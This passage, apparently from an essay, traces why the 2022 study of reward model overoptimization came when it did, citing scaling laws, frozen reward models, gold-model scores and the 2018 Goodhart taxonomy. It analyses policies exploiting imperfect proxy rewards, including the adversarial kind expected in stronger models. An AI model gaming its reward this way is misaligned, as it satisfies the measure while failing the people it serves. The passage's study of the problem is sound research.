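Gao and colleagues, who thank Jared Kaplan among others, closely followed the scaling-law tradition in planning to track two coefficients across proxy sizes and predict the scores at n = 60,000. That tradition probably explains more about the form of the 2022 paper than the arrival of any particular model does.

Their horizontal axis, the square root of the KL divergence, comes from Bai and colleagues, who published it in April 2022. The 2022 team used KL divergence mainly because it was already standard. A suitable axis made the formulas easier to find, but a researcher in 2020 who plotted the same scores against KL divergence would still have seen them rise and then fall.

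Frozen reward models became normal for practical reasons. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues kept updating the reward model during their summarization runs, and found that this made the software complicated, the experiments hard to debug and the quality of the labels hard to check. They recommended collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains, and the 2020 project adopted batches. This change made overoptimization easier to study, because a policy could move far from the reward model's training data before anyone corrected the reward model.

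Researchers also had to treat a model's score as the truth. Bai and colleagues described human comparisons between snapshots of a policy as a rigorous way to study robustness. They considered their own test with two reward models inconclusive because both models might fail in the same way. Gao and colleagues avoided this objection by asking a narrower question, in which the gold reward model's score is the truth by definition. Errors shared by both models then no longer invalidate the measurement, but they limit what it can show about people. Treating the score as the truth seems like a small step in hindsight, but it may have been harder to take when researchers were trying to learn what people want.

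Attention is the hardest factor to document, but the aims of the earlier experiments offer some evidence. Christiano and colleagues used their oracle to see whether a policy could do nearly as well without access to the true reward. Ziegler and colleagues used their classifier to find out how many labels they needed. Both groups could have measured failure with these tools, but they used them to test whether learning from preferences worked at all. That order made sense, since few people would have wanted a detailed law of how the method fails before it had been shown to work.

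The field was also small. Paul Christiano worked on the experiments of 2017, 2019 and 2020, and Jacob Hilton worked on *WebGPT* before the 2022 measurement. When so few people do most of the work, the order in which they take up questions can delay a result by a year or two. Missing equipment cannot explain the gap between 2020 and 2022, though none of this proves that a lack of attention caused it.

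### What the taxonomy contributed

The taxonomy had little visible influence on the experiment's design. Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trying different ones on their curves, and they discussed the four kinds of failure only after presenting the results. Removing that discussion would not change the formulas, the trends with proxy size or the successful prediction for best-of-n. The main text of the 2023 version names the four kinds but explains only the regressional one. It also replaces "goodharting" with "overoptimization" in its account of dataset size.

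Goodhart's law itself mattered more to the 2022 measurement than the 2018 taxonomy did. OpenAI's April 2022 post started from the popular wording of the law and described how to compare a proxy with a true objective as KL divergence grows. This comparison needs a proxy that can differ from the true objective, but it does not depend on sorting the causes into the taxonomy's four kinds. Gao and colleagues expected their measurements to help theory and hoped that others would use them to build better models of Goodhart's law for neural networks.

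"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 2018 taxonomy to interpret its curves, though the taxonomy didn't specify what to measure. The regressional kind of Goodhart's law led to the paper's proof about normal noise, and the adversarial kind led to its warning about extrapolating the trends to stronger models.

The 2018 taxonomy could have prompted a measurement much earlier. In it, Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much optimization power people direct at the proxy. Their selection threshold c already measures that power. In the example with equal variances, a threshold of 3 admits about 1.7% of options, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4.1 nats. Garrabrant's later unit, which counts sampling 2ᵏ points as k bits of optimization, is just as easy to convert. Ten bits means 1,024 samples, or 5.9 nats under best-of-n sampling.

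But Manheim and Garrabrant set out to classify failures, and their models leave the important quantities open. Their formula for a change in regime is

goal = proxy + x when the proxy is at most a, and proxy + y when it is above a

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" gives no way to find the boundary a or the offsets x and y for a real system, so a reader could choose values that produce a sharp collapse, a slight dip or no fall at all.

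Researchers starting from the taxonomy would probably have built proxies with known faults, one for each kind of failure, and compared the resulting curves. They could have done this in 2018, since it required no language model or human labels. Gao and colleagues instead studied the kind of reward model that developers were already training, whose faults nobody had deliberately introduced. This made their results more relevant to practice, but they had no known cause to compare with each curve.
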